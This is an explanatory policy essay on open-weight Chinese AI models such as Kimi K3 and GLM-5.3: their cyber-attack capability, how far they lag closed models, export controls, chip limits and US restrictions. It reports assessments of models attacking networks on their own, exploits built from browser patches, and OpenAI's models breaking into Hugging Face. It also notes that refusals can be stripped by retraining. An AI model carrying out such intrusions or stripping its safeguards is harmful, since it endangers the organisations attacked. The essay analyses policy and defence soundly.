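The testers concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself once someone has given it access to their network. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and it was deliberately built with a path for the attack. The assessment was preliminary, and the estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench.

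The scores also overstate how much capability an attacker would give up by using the open model, because an ordinary customer can't switch off a closed model's safeguards as the testers did. A criminal who can't get past those safeguards could get more help from Kimi K3, which is much less capable but whose safeguards didn't block the attacks.

### How many months behind

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how many months open-weight models trail the best closed ones. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the lag seemed to be shrinking.

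Newer figures don't clearly continue that trend. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at 6 to 7 months, based on Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different methods, so the difference between their figures doesn't necessarily mean that the gap widened. In May, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed by an average of four months across all abilities since January, a gap about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

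The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. For cyber abilities, about half a year is a reasonable current estimate, but it may not hold after a sudden advance. In April 2026, AISI saw one of the largest jumps it has recorded, with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match those models.

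The lag between closed and open models limits how long a hosted model's safeguards can keep an ability away from people who would misuse it. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January and open models are six months behind, the safeguards work until about July. Defenders can use those months to repair their systems, but they may need to work faster than they do now. In October, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox's security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

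It's harder to say how much business open models win through weaker safeguards. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) discusses a November report by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In August, 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The figure leaves out companies that run the models themselves.

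But most of this looks like ordinary price competition. American models can cost up to 30 times as much for the same amount of text. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, told the committees that they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. They would probably have made the same choice if the Chinese models had come with equally strict safeguards at the same price. These companies still lose the safeguards when they switch, but a promise not to compete on safeguards wouldn't win back many customers.

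### The decision to publish

A government can impose conditions on model weights most easily before they are released. Moonshot offered Kimi K3 as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American testers released their assessment on 23 July, early enough to give a warning, but they had no power to delay the release. The American system for reviewing new models is voluntary and reportedly doesn't cover open models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

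The Chinese government has power over Moonshot, but its intentions are mixed. On 17 July Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable, and that Beijing insists on both openness and control.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of technologies that companies can't export, or can export only with a licence. By ChinaTalk's reading, the draft would require a licence to export the weights of any model that meets one of three tests:

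- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it has at least 2 trillion weights
- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, use or safety

No released Chinese model had met the training test by late October, but four, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion weights. The ranking test could cover many more, because the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. Bloomberg's report in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, describes a narrower rule, with limits for models trained on "important data", a broad category of information that could harm national security or the economy if it leaked. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the scope is still unsettled.

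The draft bans some exports outright, including models trained on China's most sensitive "core data" and AI tools that write malicious code capable of attacking critical infrastructure. Foreign customers could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps, but installing a covered model abroad would count as an export.

Like the Western rules, the draft exempts technology that is already public. ChinaTalk notes that this gives developers a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The state newspaper Global Times reports in *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* that the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for new open-source models, so developers could go ahead once they had registered. Registration is already compulsory while the ministry considers the draft, and DeepSeek and MiniMax have completed it, according to a post by a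 state-media affiliate cited in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

So far, China's system gives it advance notice of releases more than a way to stop them. But China could withhold the automatic licence from a model that worried it. That would do more to limit open weights than any agreement among Western governments, since the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. It is uncertain whether China would use this power for safety. ChinaTalk observes that China has mostly used this list for technologies that give it leverage over other countries.

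Some developers have already become more careful. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, report that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent and Moonshot reduced their latest models' ability to help with cyberattacks. Z.ai reviewed GLM-5.3's security and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights in August. The companies had their own reasons for caution, since the security firm CrowdStrike had found hackers using DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries.

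Removing an ability from a model before release is one of the few safeguards that carry over to every copy. Built-in refusals protect much less, because retraining can remove them. Teaching a model a skill it lacks should take more data and computing power than removing refusals, though a state could probably obtain both.

### Chips, hosting and support

Suppliers can also slow the next open model by restricting the chips used to train it. VOA reports that GLM-5.5, which Z.ai was expected to release in November, may not appear until early 2027 or later because of the new American limits on remote access to chips. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects such limits to hurt the large training runs that build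 a model's basic abilities, and thinks measures against distillation affect the smaller updates in between.

These limits work only while Chinese developers need foreign chips. According to Singh, former OpenAI researcher Will DePue found that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which can't legally go to China. DeepSeek plans to train its next generation, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips in 2027. If that succeeds, American chip rules will have less influence over what DeepSeek publishes.

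Chip limits also delay a careful developer as much as a careless one, so they give neither a reason to test a model before publishing it. A licence could instead let a developer rent more computing power if it promised to have large models tested before release. Because releases are public, suppliers could check whether the developer kept its promise and refuse the next contract if it didn't.

Many customers never handle the weights of the open models they use. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through approved providers in the United States. Such a provider can check customers and screen their requests, just as the developer of a closed model can. A government could require these checks of every large host on its territory, whichever country the model came from. A determined attacker would avoid these hosts and run the model independently. The 35 H100s needed are far fewer than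 the 758 it takes to exceed the limit in the American rule on overseas data centres. But most attackers don't have a million dollars' worth of chips, so conditions on hosts would still make misuse harder.

The developer also keeps some influence through later versions, which companies will need if they want to keep up. Moonshot could give the next release first, or only, to hosts that screen their customers. This is weaker than a nuclear supplier's control over fuel, because a downloaded model keeps working just as well without new releases, while a reactor stops without fuel.

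### Restricting the users

American proposals have mostly focused on the people who use Chinese models. Axios reported that the administration has considered putting Chinese developers on a sanctions list, issuing security warnings, and making American companies that host the models liable for them (summarised in The Decoder, *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*). In July the White House reportedly preferred banning particular models to banning all of them (The Decoder, *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*).

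By early December it had done much less than that. Global Times' *Reported US plan to expose firms using Chinese AI slammed* says that in October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. In November officials were discussing whether to make companies such as Airbnb disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, as Reuters reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The House report instead recommends building up American open-weight models, which Uren strongly supports. That would give companies an alternative to Chinese suppliers, but it would also make more capable weights available to everyone.

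Supporters of open models argue that restrictions would hurt the wrong people. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* cites two industry letters from July. In one, Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others wrote that open weights keep the gains of AI from concentrating in a few companies, and may be one of the most important routes to safety. In the other, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 founders and companies called a ban "a tax on intelligence" that their foreign competitors wouldn't face. The Atlantic Council wants governments to punish harmful conduct rather than restrict the code.

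They also argue that open weights help defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, hosted models blocked Hugging Face's efforts to analyse the attack, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own systems. Clem Delangue, its chief executive, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly. AISI adds that users can keep their data private, and that no provider can change or withdraw a model they have downloaded. Anthropic's customers lacked that protection in June, when the US government's letter cut them off from two models.

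Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft sells access to the models. According to the New York Times, Anthropic and OpenAI have privately lobbied for restrictions on cheaper Chinese rivals, although OpenAI later signed an open letter against regulating open weights.

The proposals would do little about misuse abroad. If the United States banned Kimi K3, Airbnb would comply, but Larch would keep its copy. Even at home, officials would have to decide what counts as a Chinese model. Anysphere built its coding model, Composer 2, on an earlier version of Kimi, and a ban that exempted such derivatives would be easy to avoid. If the ban included them, American companies could lose products they had spent money improving.
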